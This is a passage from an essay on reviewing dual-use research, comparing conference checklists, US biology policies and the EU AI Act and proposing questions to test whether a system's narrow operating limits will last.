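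Some authors don't mention misuse even when they write about attacks. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers about attacks on language software and defences against them. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers. Only 37% mentioned misuse, and none discussed dual use, which the researchers counted separately. None reported warning a software maker about a weakness before publishing it, although such warnings are standard practice in computer security.

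Researchers also disagreed in these papers about whether there was any misuse risk to discuss. Some who had built defences described misuse as unlikely or impossible, while others warned that attackers could study their defence to get around it.

Lent and colleagues chose the papers by searching for keywords such as "backdoor" and "inversion", and they estimate that their sample covers about 35% of the work on the subject at the main language conferences. Some of the papers date from 2019, before the conferences had checklists, so a survey of only recent papers might find more discussion of misuse.

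It might not find better discussion, though, because Lent and colleagues recorded only whether a paper mentioned misuse anywhere. A paper that named a danger and dismissed it in one sentence would count the same as one that analysed it. Makino and colleagues' paper would have counted as discussing misuse of their lip reader, and so would a paper that said "we see no risk of surveillance because our method needs frontal faces".

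### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, wanted researchers to look further ahead. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more about the possible harms of their work and make it normal to discuss them. Research leaders should review those harms earlier in a project and praise staff who identify them. Conferences and journals should consider possible harms in peer review and set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

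The Partnership refers throughout to "downstream" consequences, which include what other people build on a result, so the portrait team would have to consider crowds. Early review also takes place while a team can still choose a different dataset or decide not to release the trained model. By the time the team fills in a conference checklist, it has done the work and usually wants to publish.

These recommendations are voluntary, however, and they do not specify how a reviewer should judge a team's claim that a limit will last.

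### Human-subjects review

American universities send most studies of people to an institutional review board. A federal regulation known as the Common Rule requires these boards to weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

Under the regulation, a review board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the research risks it is responsible for. The regulation gives a study's possible effect on public policy as an example. The wording dates from 1981, and the government kept it when it revised the Common Rule in the 2010s.

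A review board can count the value of new knowledge in favour of a study, but it can't count the harm that people may later do with that knowledge against it. For the language decoder in Texas, a board could ask whether 16 hours in a scanner was too much for a volunteer and whether the recordings were secure. It could also consider that decoders might help people who can no longer speak. It was not responsible for considering whether a government might one day use a better decoder on prisoners.

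The clause usefully prevents a review board from blocking, for example, a study of welfare fraud because its members dislike what politicians might do with the results. Review boards also have no particular skill at forecasting technology. But the clause leaves misuse for someone else to consider, and at most universities nobody has that job for research on faces or brains.

The clause probably doesn't stop a board from considering what might later happen to the participants' own recordings. If someone learns to extract more from old brain scans, the people scanned may lose privacy because they took part. That is a risk to participants rather than an effect of applying the findings. Since 2019, consent forms for studies that collect identifiable private information have had to state whether researchers may reuse the data after removing the names. A form can meet this requirement without mentioning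 that future decoders may recover more from a scan than today's can.

Approval from an institutional review board can make a paper look more thoroughly reviewed than it is. NeurIPS asks authors who studied people whether they had this approval or an equivalent. A "yes" means that somebody checked the risks to volunteers, but a reader could easily think that somebody had also checked the risk of misuse.

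### American rules for dual-use biology

Biologists have had to answer questions about misuse for longer than AI researchers have. The US government adopted a policy on dual-use research in 2012 and added rules for research institutions in 2014. Both policies applied only to seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed germs and toxins.

Their definition covered research that, "based on current understanding", reviewers could reasonably expect to provide knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied" to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* quotes this wording. Reviewers had to forecast only what the research would produce, and the misuse had to be direct. If a result would become dangerous only after another laboratory had improved it, a reviewer could reasonably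 conclude that it did not qualify.

Institutions were free to review research outside the policies' scope, but without federal oversight, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office.

In May 2024 the government issued a new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), with a longer list of germs and toxins and a different test. Its definition, reproduced in Texas Tech University's *Appendix A*, covers results that "could be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". This is a little wider than "directly" because it explicitly includes results that need a small change first.

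Face recognition shows how much the test's result depends on what counts as a "minor" change. The 2002 correction for turned heads needed no change to the recogniser, so a reviewer might well have called it minor. But recognising people in crowds took a new kind of program and millions of labelled photographs, which was clearly not a minor change. A reviewer applying the test in 2001 would therefore probably have judged the portrait recogniser harmless, at least for use on crowds.

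It is also unclear what reviewers should measure. A modification may require little money but rare skill, or be easy for one laboratory and hard for another. If AI agents can do more of the work, a modification that was major when reviewers approved a project may be minor by the time somebody tries it.

Some of the people who were supposed to apply the policy complained about its wording as a whole. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants called the language "nebulous" and "very open to interpretation", and worried that institutions would apply the same rules very differently. The organisers invited them through professional networks, so their views may not be typical.

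The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That same month, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its revision or replacement, so there was little time to see whether the test worked.

### The July 2026 policy

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and has no fixed list of biological agents. The ban covers any project that studies a biological agent, could seriously harm society, and aims at, produces, or runs a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread, or resistant to treatment.

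Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can still get funding, but an independent federal body must first confirm that it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". It excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

Reviewers therefore have to estimate the probability that a project will produce something dangerous. Testing the persistence premise would also require estimating a probability, but it would concern what anyone might do with the results later. The definition no longer includes how much modification a misuser would need.

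Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make a harmless virus spread more easily, and says that the method works only on that virus. The project may pass review, because a harmless virus is unlikely to have serious consequences for society. If a second laboratory proposes to try the method on a dangerous virus, the ban applies. So the policy can stop someone from extending the method to dangerous viruses only when they apply for federal money to do it. A group that doesn't need federal money can still read the first laboratory's paper and try the method on a dangerous virus.

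A strict reviewer might still object to the first project. The policy requires researchers to consider "informational" risks and includes an "information hazard" among the consequences that can count as serious. It is hard to predict how broadly reviewers will apply these provisions. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, an analysis for a law firm, Baer (2026) also lists as an open question the line between a "substantial risk" and a mere potential, which determines whether a laboratory faces a ban or a review.

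The policy is stronger than a conference checklist in two ways. First, researchers must keep evaluating their work while it continues. If "the research or context changes" in a way that raises the risk of a project the federal body has reviewed, they should stop and notify the funder. A discovery in another laboratory could presumably count as a change of context, so this comes close to requiring researchers to check whether a limit still holds. Second, institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared no such risk.

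But the monitoring covers only proposed and ongoing research. Once a project has ended and its paper is public, nobody has to check whether the limit that made the project acceptable still holds, and stopping the work would no longer help.

The policy leaves most of the decision about publishing to journals, which "should consider" procedures for reviewing risky manuscripts. Authors can avoid journals by posting preprints, as Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They searched 52,713 biology preprints for terms from dual-use rules, which left 2,361, and had a language model score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent. The model flagged 232. If the rest of the 2,361 were similar, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged. This figure roughly measures how often sensitive subjects come up, not how many preprints are dangerous. No experts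 checked the model's scores at scale, and the scores often differed when repeated.

### Biology done on a computer

The 2026 policy applies its usual tests when a researcher proposes to make a computer-designed agent in a laboratory. But it doesn't prohibit "purely computational" research, even if that research designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

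A team that trains a genome model like Evo 2 can therefore release it without passing these tests, and so can a team that retrains the model on the viruses its developers left out. The policy applies when somebody proposes to turn a design into an organism. This is a sensible point for a check because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But the policy covers federally funded laboratories, and people who intend harm are unlikely to seek federal funding. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged institutions to oversee some computational work.

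The White House science office is to convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes this as the administration's alternative to banning funding for biological research that uses AI. A group that watches a whole field could notice when a limit is about to be overcome, which a reviewer of a single paper can't easily do. But the policy doesn't specify what the group should measure, or what should happen if it finds a model has become dangerous.

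The science office must also review the whole policy at least every four years, taking account of new technology. At the pace METR measured, AI time horizons would double about 13 times in four years. That trend may well slow, but a review every four years could still come long after an operating limit has disappeared.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates face recognition differently. It defines a remote biometric identification system as one for identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparing their biometric data with a database. The strictest rules don't apply to systems that only verify a claimed identity.

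That boundary is almost the same as the portrait team's operating limit. A recogniser at a passport gate is on the permitted side because the traveller knowingly presents a face. If somebody makes the same recogniser work on passers-by and sells it for that purpose, it becomes a remote identification system and the stricter rules apply. Nobody had to predict when this would happen, because the law applies to the wider range whenever a system reaches it.

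The Act's definition of biometric identification includes behaviour as well as physical features, so it also covers systems that recognise people by their walk. A regulator that had banned only face recognition in public would have needed a new rule for gait recognition.

The EU AI Act's strictest rule on remote biometric identification bans police from using it in real time in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in serious crimes. The Act does not generally ban searching recorded video afterwards, but it classes systems that do this as high-risk and requires police to get authorisation for some searches. It also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which covers some of the agencies most likely to track a government's critics.

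The definition may also exclude compelled cooperation. If a police officer orders a driver to look into a phone, the driver's involvement is arguably active, even if unwilling. Other laws on policing and data protection still apply, but the distinction between posed and unposed faces does not protect someone who is forced to pose.

The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

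These dates make little difference to the portrait team, because the Act largely exempts research. It doesn't apply to systems or models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and development on any system before it is sold or put into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore develop a recogniser for crowds and publish a paper about it without meeting the Act's requirements for a product.

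The duties apply to whoever turns the research into a product. A company that took the portrait team's model and changed its purpose to watching crowds would count as the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to assess risks throughout the system's life, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This division of labour is reasonable because the company knows much more than the portrait team about where the cameras will go. But it works only where the EU can enforce its law, so it doesn't stop a police force elsewhere from reading the same paper and building the same system.

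### How far each rule looks ahead

The table compares what each test covers. The entries in the last column are interpretations of each test's wording, and a strict reviewer might reach different answers.

| Rule | Test | What it looks at | A result that is narrow today |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | "Direct path" to negative applications | The result as it stands, perhaps after small changes | Authors can argue that the path is indirect |
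| ACL Rolling Review checklist | "A path" to negative applications | Can include later work | Authors may discuss wider uses |
| NeurIPS code of ethics | "Foreseeable situations" of harm | Can include later work | Authors should consider wider uses |
| Partnership on AI | Downstream consequences | The line of research | Authors and reviewers should discuss wider uses |
| Common Rule | Risks to participants | The study as it stands | Later misuse is out of scope |
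| US policies of 2012 and 2014 | "Directly misapplied" | The result as it stands | Usually passes |
| US policy of 2024 | "No, or only minor, modification" | The result after small changes | Passes if misuse needs major changes |
| US policy of 2026 | "Substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome | What the project may produce while it runs | Passes if the project itself is unlikely to produce anything dangerous |
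| EU AI Act | Identification without active involvement | The system that somebody sells or uses | Research is exempt; a later product for crowds is not |

Few of these rules would apply to the portrait team. If it works at an American university and trains its recogniser on publicly posted photographs, the review board may decide that this isn't human-subjects research, because the photographs are not private information. The life-science policies don't cover faces, and the EU exempts research. The conference checklist would still apply, but the team can avoid it by posting the paper online instead of submitting it to a conference.

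## Criteria that would anticipate a wider range

None of these rules would make the portrait team find out how long its limit is likely to last, but a reviewer could make the team do so by asking seven questions. Most papers would never face these questions, because they apply only when somebody gives a narrow operating range as a reason to publish. Several are adapted from published frameworks, and the others are new.

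### Naming the limit and the misuser

A reviewer should first ask which limit the safety claim rests on and what causes it. A useful answer would be "It fails on heads turned more than 35 degrees, because nearly all the training pictures were frontal," since readers can see that different pictures might remove the limit. "It doesn't work on crowds" is too vague. The team can support a specific claim by changing one condition at a time, such as the angle of the head while the light stays the same, and reporting where the errors begin.

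The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a report for the US Defense Department, lists the obstacles to each worrying use of synthetic biology and the developments to monitor. For example, limited knowledge of the microbes that live in the human body was the obstacle to altering them harmfully, so the development to monitor was better knowledge of them. The report separates gaps in knowledge from gaps in technology. For AI, a reviewer should also separate shortages that money can end from information missing from the recording.

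How far a system falls short depends on who is misusing it, so the team has to name a misuser and estimate the lowest performance that person could use. Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin. Further training often improves a model, so a misuse that is only slightly out of reach should count as plausible. Suppose a stalker needs a program that recognises a woman on at least half of her visits home, and the released program recognises her on 35%. If retraining typically removes a third of the misses, the retrained program would recognise her on about 57% of visits, and the reviewer should treat the misuse as feasible.

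Someone other than the stalker may retrain the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide the people who might misuse a downloadable model into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with a developer's resources. They point out that a professional team can modify a model and release it again for ordinary users to run. So the reviewer should consider both what the least demanding misuser needs and what the most capable engineer might supply.

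### Trend and funding

The trend that matters is in results on tests outside the operating range. Jonathan Tucker came close to asking for this in his 2012 book on dual-use biology and chemistry, *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*. According to Sprinkle's (2013) review in *BioScience*, Tucker had his contributors assess each technology's maturity, its rate of advance and how imminent the risk was. But a single rate for face recognition would have combined results on portraits and crowds, which improved at different times.

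To measure the trend, a reviewer needs at least two results on the same difficult test, preferably years apart, but often there are none. Makino and colleagues never tested their lip reader on street cameras, so a reviewer would have had to record the trend as "unknown", and an unknown trend is not evidence that the limit will last.

Funding is easier to check, because funders who want to remove a limit often publish calls for proposals. The call for BRIAR, which was available in 2020, gave target error rates for software that would recognise people from drones. The funder need not intend any misuse. In its list of developments to monitor, the National Academies marked those that commercial demand would probably drive. A lack of announced funding is weaker evidence that a limit will last, since an intelligence agency may be paying for the work in secret.

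### Trying to extend the range before release

A team can learn more by trying to extend its system's range. The Partnership on AI already suggests that researchers ask how someone could modify their system to cause harm, and how much computing each modification would take. It mentions training the model further on different data and using the original data to train a more powerful model.

OpenAI made such an attempt in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do with it. Overall, the retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk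 in both fields. In biology, it may have been slightly more capable than other downloadable models of the time. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could train the model to reach the "High" level, and whether its release would significantly advance what downloadable models could do in biology. The first question is close to a test of the persistence premise, although it covers only what attackers could do with the methods of 2025. The second is a version of the contribution premise. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on the second question alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before.

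This kind of test is becoming standard advice for downloadable models. Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious retraining, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

The portrait team could run a much cheaper version. Suppose it retrains its recogniser on 1,000 pictures of turned heads, and the program misses 60% of people. With 10,000 pictures, it misses 42%, so the tenfold increase has cut the miss rate by 30%. If each further tenfold increase does the same, four more would bring the miss rate to about 10%, using 100 million pictures.

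In 2002, 100 million pictures would have looked like a safe limit. Ten years later, Facebook's users were uploading more than that every day. The team should therefore publish the estimate of 100 million as well as its opinion that nobody has that many pictures, so that others can notice when somebody does.

A failed attempt is reassuring only if the team tried hard. Let p be the chance that a cheap way of extending the range exists, and s the chance that the attempt would find it if it did. After a failure, the chance that a cheap way exists is

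p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If p is 50% and a serious attempt would succeed 60% of the time, a failure lowers p to 29%. If the attempt was half-hearted and would have succeeded only 10% of the time, p is still 47%, so the team has learned almost nothing.

Some attempts would be wrong or too dangerous to make, such as making a virus more contagious to find out whether it's possible, or forcing a prisoner into a scanner. Researchers could instead test a decoder on volunteers who try to resist it, though this is a weaker test. If an attempt succeeds, the team should keep the extended version private, as OpenAI did with its retrained models, and publish the error rate and approximate cost.

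### What to release, and when to look again

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that ideas, code and trained models help different people, so a team could also test which part of its release would do most to extend the range. It could give three colleagues a month each to make the method work on turned heads, the first with only the paper, the second with the code as well, and the third with the paper, code and training pictures. If only the third succeeds, the pictures deserve the most care.

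Finally, the criteria should name the event that would reopen the decision. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or form of release change materially. Those are changes the developer makes, but other people's work can also remove a limit. For the portrait recogniser, the event might be any public test in which a program misses fewer than 10% of people whose heads are turned by 45 degrees. Somebody has to watch for such a result. If the team has already released everything when it appears, it can only warn the public.

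| Question | Evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Which limit does the safety claim rest on, and what causes it? | Error rates as one condition changes | Naming the limit: National Academies. Sorting by cause, as here: new |
| How far is the system from what a misuser needs? | A named misuser, a minimum performance and a safety margin | Goldstein and Sastry |
| What is the trend outside the range? | Repeated results on the same hard test | Rate of advance: Tucker's book. Measuring it outside the range: new |
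| Is anyone funded to remove the limit? | Calls for proposals, contracts, commercial demand | New, though the National Academies marked commercial demand |
| What happens when the authors try to extend the range? | Results and cost of a serious attempt | Partnership on AI; Wallace and colleagues |
| Which part of the release would help most? | Attempts with the paper alone, then with code and data | Shevlane and Dafoe. The experiment: new |
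| What event should reopen the decision? | A measurable result and somebody to watch for it | National Academies; Tse and colleagues |

The rule for combining the answers is also new. If the system already does what a misuser needs, its narrow range does not protect against misuse. If money could remove the limit, and there is also at least one of a rising trend, a funder or a successful attempt to remove it, the team should assume that the range will widen. The team can then rely only on the contribution premise, and should consider holding back the part that would help a misuser most. If a serious attempt fails and there is no rising trend, the team can publish and state what event would change its mind.

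### Staged, restricted and delayed release

A team that wants to hold something back can release its work in stages, restrict who gets it, or delay it.

In a staged release, each step makes more available than the one before. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested starting with the paper, then letting people use the model through a website or programming interface, and publishing the weights last. GLM-5.3, a recent model from the Chinese company Z.AI, followed roughly this order. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that approved security partners tested the model first, other users then got access, and the weights were published only after the safety evaluations. At each stage the developer can cancel the next one, but it can't take back what it has already published.

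Restricted access can mean that people use the model on the developer's computers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. The developer also can't take back answers that users have already received. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a well-funded adversary may steal the weights or train its own model on the hosted model's answers.

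Hosting a capability also does not protect against misuse if the host is willing to serve misusers. Clearview AI kept its face search on its own systems and sold searches to the police.

A team can also give copies of its data or model only to approved researchers. This is often more practical for a university, which may not be able to run a service for years. Vetting applicants well is hard because, as the Partnership on AI notes, anyone can claim to be a researcher. If a recipient leaks a copy, the team can no longer control who has access, and the history of MS-Celeb-1M suggests that copies would stay in use for years.

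The Partnership on AI distinguishes three kinds of delay: waiting until protective measures are in place, waiting until a date announced in advance, and waiting for an event, such as another group coming close to the same result. To protect a research team's claim to the discovery during the delay, it suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that can later prove the paper existed without revealing its contents. Delay gives the team time to change its mind, but it gives no control over how the paper is used after publication.

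Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. Commey models a period in which selected defenders get a system before everyone else. It gives them a head start only if they finish their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the period ends. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

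μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's baseline λ of 0.95 and defenders who need a year on average to prepare, a six-month delay succeeds 32% of the time. Even an endless delay would succeed only 51% of the time, because adversaries often acquire the capability before defenders are ready.

| Option | What the team can still change | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The stages still to come | The stages already public |
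| Use on the developer's computers | Who has access, the safeguards, the model itself | Answers already given; stolen or imitated models |
| Copies for approved researchers | Who gets further copies | Copies that recipients leak |
| Delayed publication | The whole decision, until publication | Anything after publication; discovery by others in the meantime |

### Three decisions in retrospect

The procedure can be tried on three past cases, using only the evidence available at the time. The portrait team's review is set in early 2003, just after the report on the 2002 vendor test came out. The language decoder's review is set in spring 2023, before the paper came out in *Nature Neuroscience*. In the third case, an imaginary team in 2019 has a program that distinguishes lies from truths in laboratory videos of faces with 75% accuracy.

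| Question | Portrait recogniser, 2003 | Language decoder, 2023 | Facial lie detector, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and cause | Turned heads and outdoor light; too little data and engineering | Hours of personal data; a scanner; a person who doesn't resist | Volunteers who lie on request; faces may not show lies, and real cases rarely have a known answer |
| Distance from a misuser's needs | Large for tracking critics across a city | Large for reading a prisoner who resists | Large for catching liars; none for bluffing a suspect |
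| Trend outside the range | Unknown outdoors; indoor errors halved in two years | Picture decoders already moved between people; nothing on resistance | None visible |
| Funding | Yes, from US security agencies | Yes, for medical use; none known for overcoming resistance | Yes, from the European Union |
| Attempt to extend | Correcting turned heads raised success from 26% to 84% | Other people's decoders failed unchanged; resistance worked | No convincing test on real interviews |
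| Most helpful part | Labelled pictures in varied conditions | Long recordings from the original participants | The finished program |
| Event to reopen | A large new set of everyday photographs, or outdoor errors near indoor ones | A decoder that needs about an hour of data, or one that defeats resistance | Clear success on real interviews where the truth is known |
| Decision | Publish the paper; restrict the pictures; drop the claim about crowds | Publish; try a converter first; narrow the claim about cooperation | Publish the paper; don't distribute the program |

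In the portrait case, the team would have had to give up the premise that the limits would persist. The best product of 2002 wrongly rejected 46% of genuine users outdoors. If outdoor errors had halved every two years, as indoor errors had just done, they would have fallen to 5% in about six and a half years. Nobody knew whether they would, and people in crowds are harder to recognize than people who cooperate outdoors. But governments would still have critics to track in 2010 or 2020, so even much slower progress would have mattered.

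Ten companies already had products in the test, so the team could still have defended the contribution premise, and the decision is therefore to publish the paper. It would probably have changed little, because the photographs that later mattered most came from social networks. But having named a shortage of data as a cause, the team could have watched for large new collections, and might have reopened the decision when Labeled Faces in the Wild came out in 2007.

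For the language decoder, the answers differ between the three limits. Converters could already adapt picture decoders from one person to another, so a reviewer could have asked the Texas team to try one on language. If its three participants had heard some of the same stories, the team could have done this without new scans by using only an hour of data from one of them. The announcement could have said that a few volunteers had defeated one decoder, instead of answering "No" to whether a regime could use it on prisoners.

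None of this justifies keeping the decoder secret, because the other two limits still held and other laboratories needed the details to help people who can't speak. By February 2025, Tang and Huth had published a method that needed only about 70 minutes of data, which would have triggered a second review. That review would have focused on volunteers in film studies and what their consent forms should tell them.

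No single answer should decide the matter. For example, the European Union was paying for a lie detector for its borders, so a reviewer who looked only at funding would have expected one soon. But no program had a convincing record on real cases, so it would have been premature to be alarmed about governments reliably reading lies from faces.

The imaginary team's program would still have been harmful at a border. Suppose 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying about something serious. A program that is right 75% of the time flags 75 of them, along with 2,475 honest travellers, so only about 3% of the people it flags are lying. An officer who wants an excuse to question somebody may use it anyway. That misuse is possible without any improvement to the program, which is why the research is published but the finished program is withheld.

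### Hindsight

All three reviews used only evidence from the time, but that evidence was chosen with hindsight. The report on the 2002 vendor test is long, and the correction for turned heads is much easier to pick out if one knows that turned heads later stopped being a problem. Including a limit that held helps a little, but it doesn't show that the procedure would have worked.

A fair test of the questions would have to use new papers. Reviewers could apply the questions to each paper, write down the probability that each limit will be overcome within five years, and later compare their forecasts with what happened. One common measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the limit was overcome and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who said 70% scores 0.09 if the limit is overcome and 0.49 if it is not. Somebody who always says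 50% scores 0.25, so the procedure is useful only if its users average below 0.25.

The National Academies published a list of obstacles to misuse in 2018, before anyone knew which would disappear, and somebody could now check it against what has happened since. They called their assessment a snapshot and thought it impossible to predict precisely when the developments would occur, so the list can test only whether they were watching the right things.

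### Almost anything could be extended

The procedure does not condemn a method just because it could work more widely one day, which might be said of every method. The team has to name a misuser, estimate what that person needs, and report what happened when somebody tried to extend the range. The lie detector passes the criterion on future accuracy because there is no sign of progress towards making it work in real cases.

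The procedure has the opposite weakness with general methods. The inventors of convolutional networks did not claim that a narrow range kept the networks safe, so no reviewer would have asked the seven questions, although the networks later did much to extend face recognition. Reviewing single papers is a poor way to deal with such methods. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* argues that governing biology should start from understanding science as a social system, and that training, funding and oversight need to change along with publication. For AI, a funder that sees many projects is better placed than a conference reviewer to notice that a general method is removing limits across a field.

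### The cost to legitimate research

Restrictions delay useful work as well as misuse. If 200 research groups each lose two weeks applying for a dataset, the field loses nearly eight years of working time. Researchers without well-known colleagues or a famous university may never get access. Other researchers can't check a result without the material behind it.

Restriction may also delay defenders longer than sophisticated adversaries. In Commey's baseline, these adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model in about 1.05 years on average, and defenders in 1.43. After a year, about 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still be without one, so an immediate release would have helped a larger share of defenders. However, opportunistic attackers rarely find substitutes and would gain most from a release. The figures are assumptions, and the balance is different for face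 recognition, where owning a recogniser does little to protect anyone from being recognised.

Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting a capability is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted. The procedure helps with the third condition because it identifies the part of a release that matters most. Under the procedure, the paper is published in all three retrospective cases, and in the decoder's case everything else is released too. But the seven questions don't measure the benefits of a release, so they aren't enough to decide whether a restriction is worth losing eight years of other people's work.

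### Authors as judges of their own work

The people who know a system best usually want to publish it. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees who believe their company wants to ship a product may play down risks or avoid looking for new ones. This is a serious problem for the attempt to extend the range, because people who want a reassuring result can get one most easily by not trying very hard.

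Instead of having its own staff run the tests, a company can hire outside experts, who may have to sign agreements that stop them from speaking publicly. Alternatively, an independent body can oversee the tests. The Partnership on AI has proposed a pool of experts to advise on difficult decisions, including social scientists and representatives of the people a technology might harm.

The procedure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it makes a poor answer easier to spot. Readers can check a statement such as "We spent two weeks on turned heads, using 10,000 pictures, and the miss rate fell from 60% to 42%", unlike "The risk is very low". A rival laboratory can also repeat the attempt if it has the material. If the team withholds the material, a conference could ask a second group to make the attempt in confidence, with the same budget, before accepting the paper.
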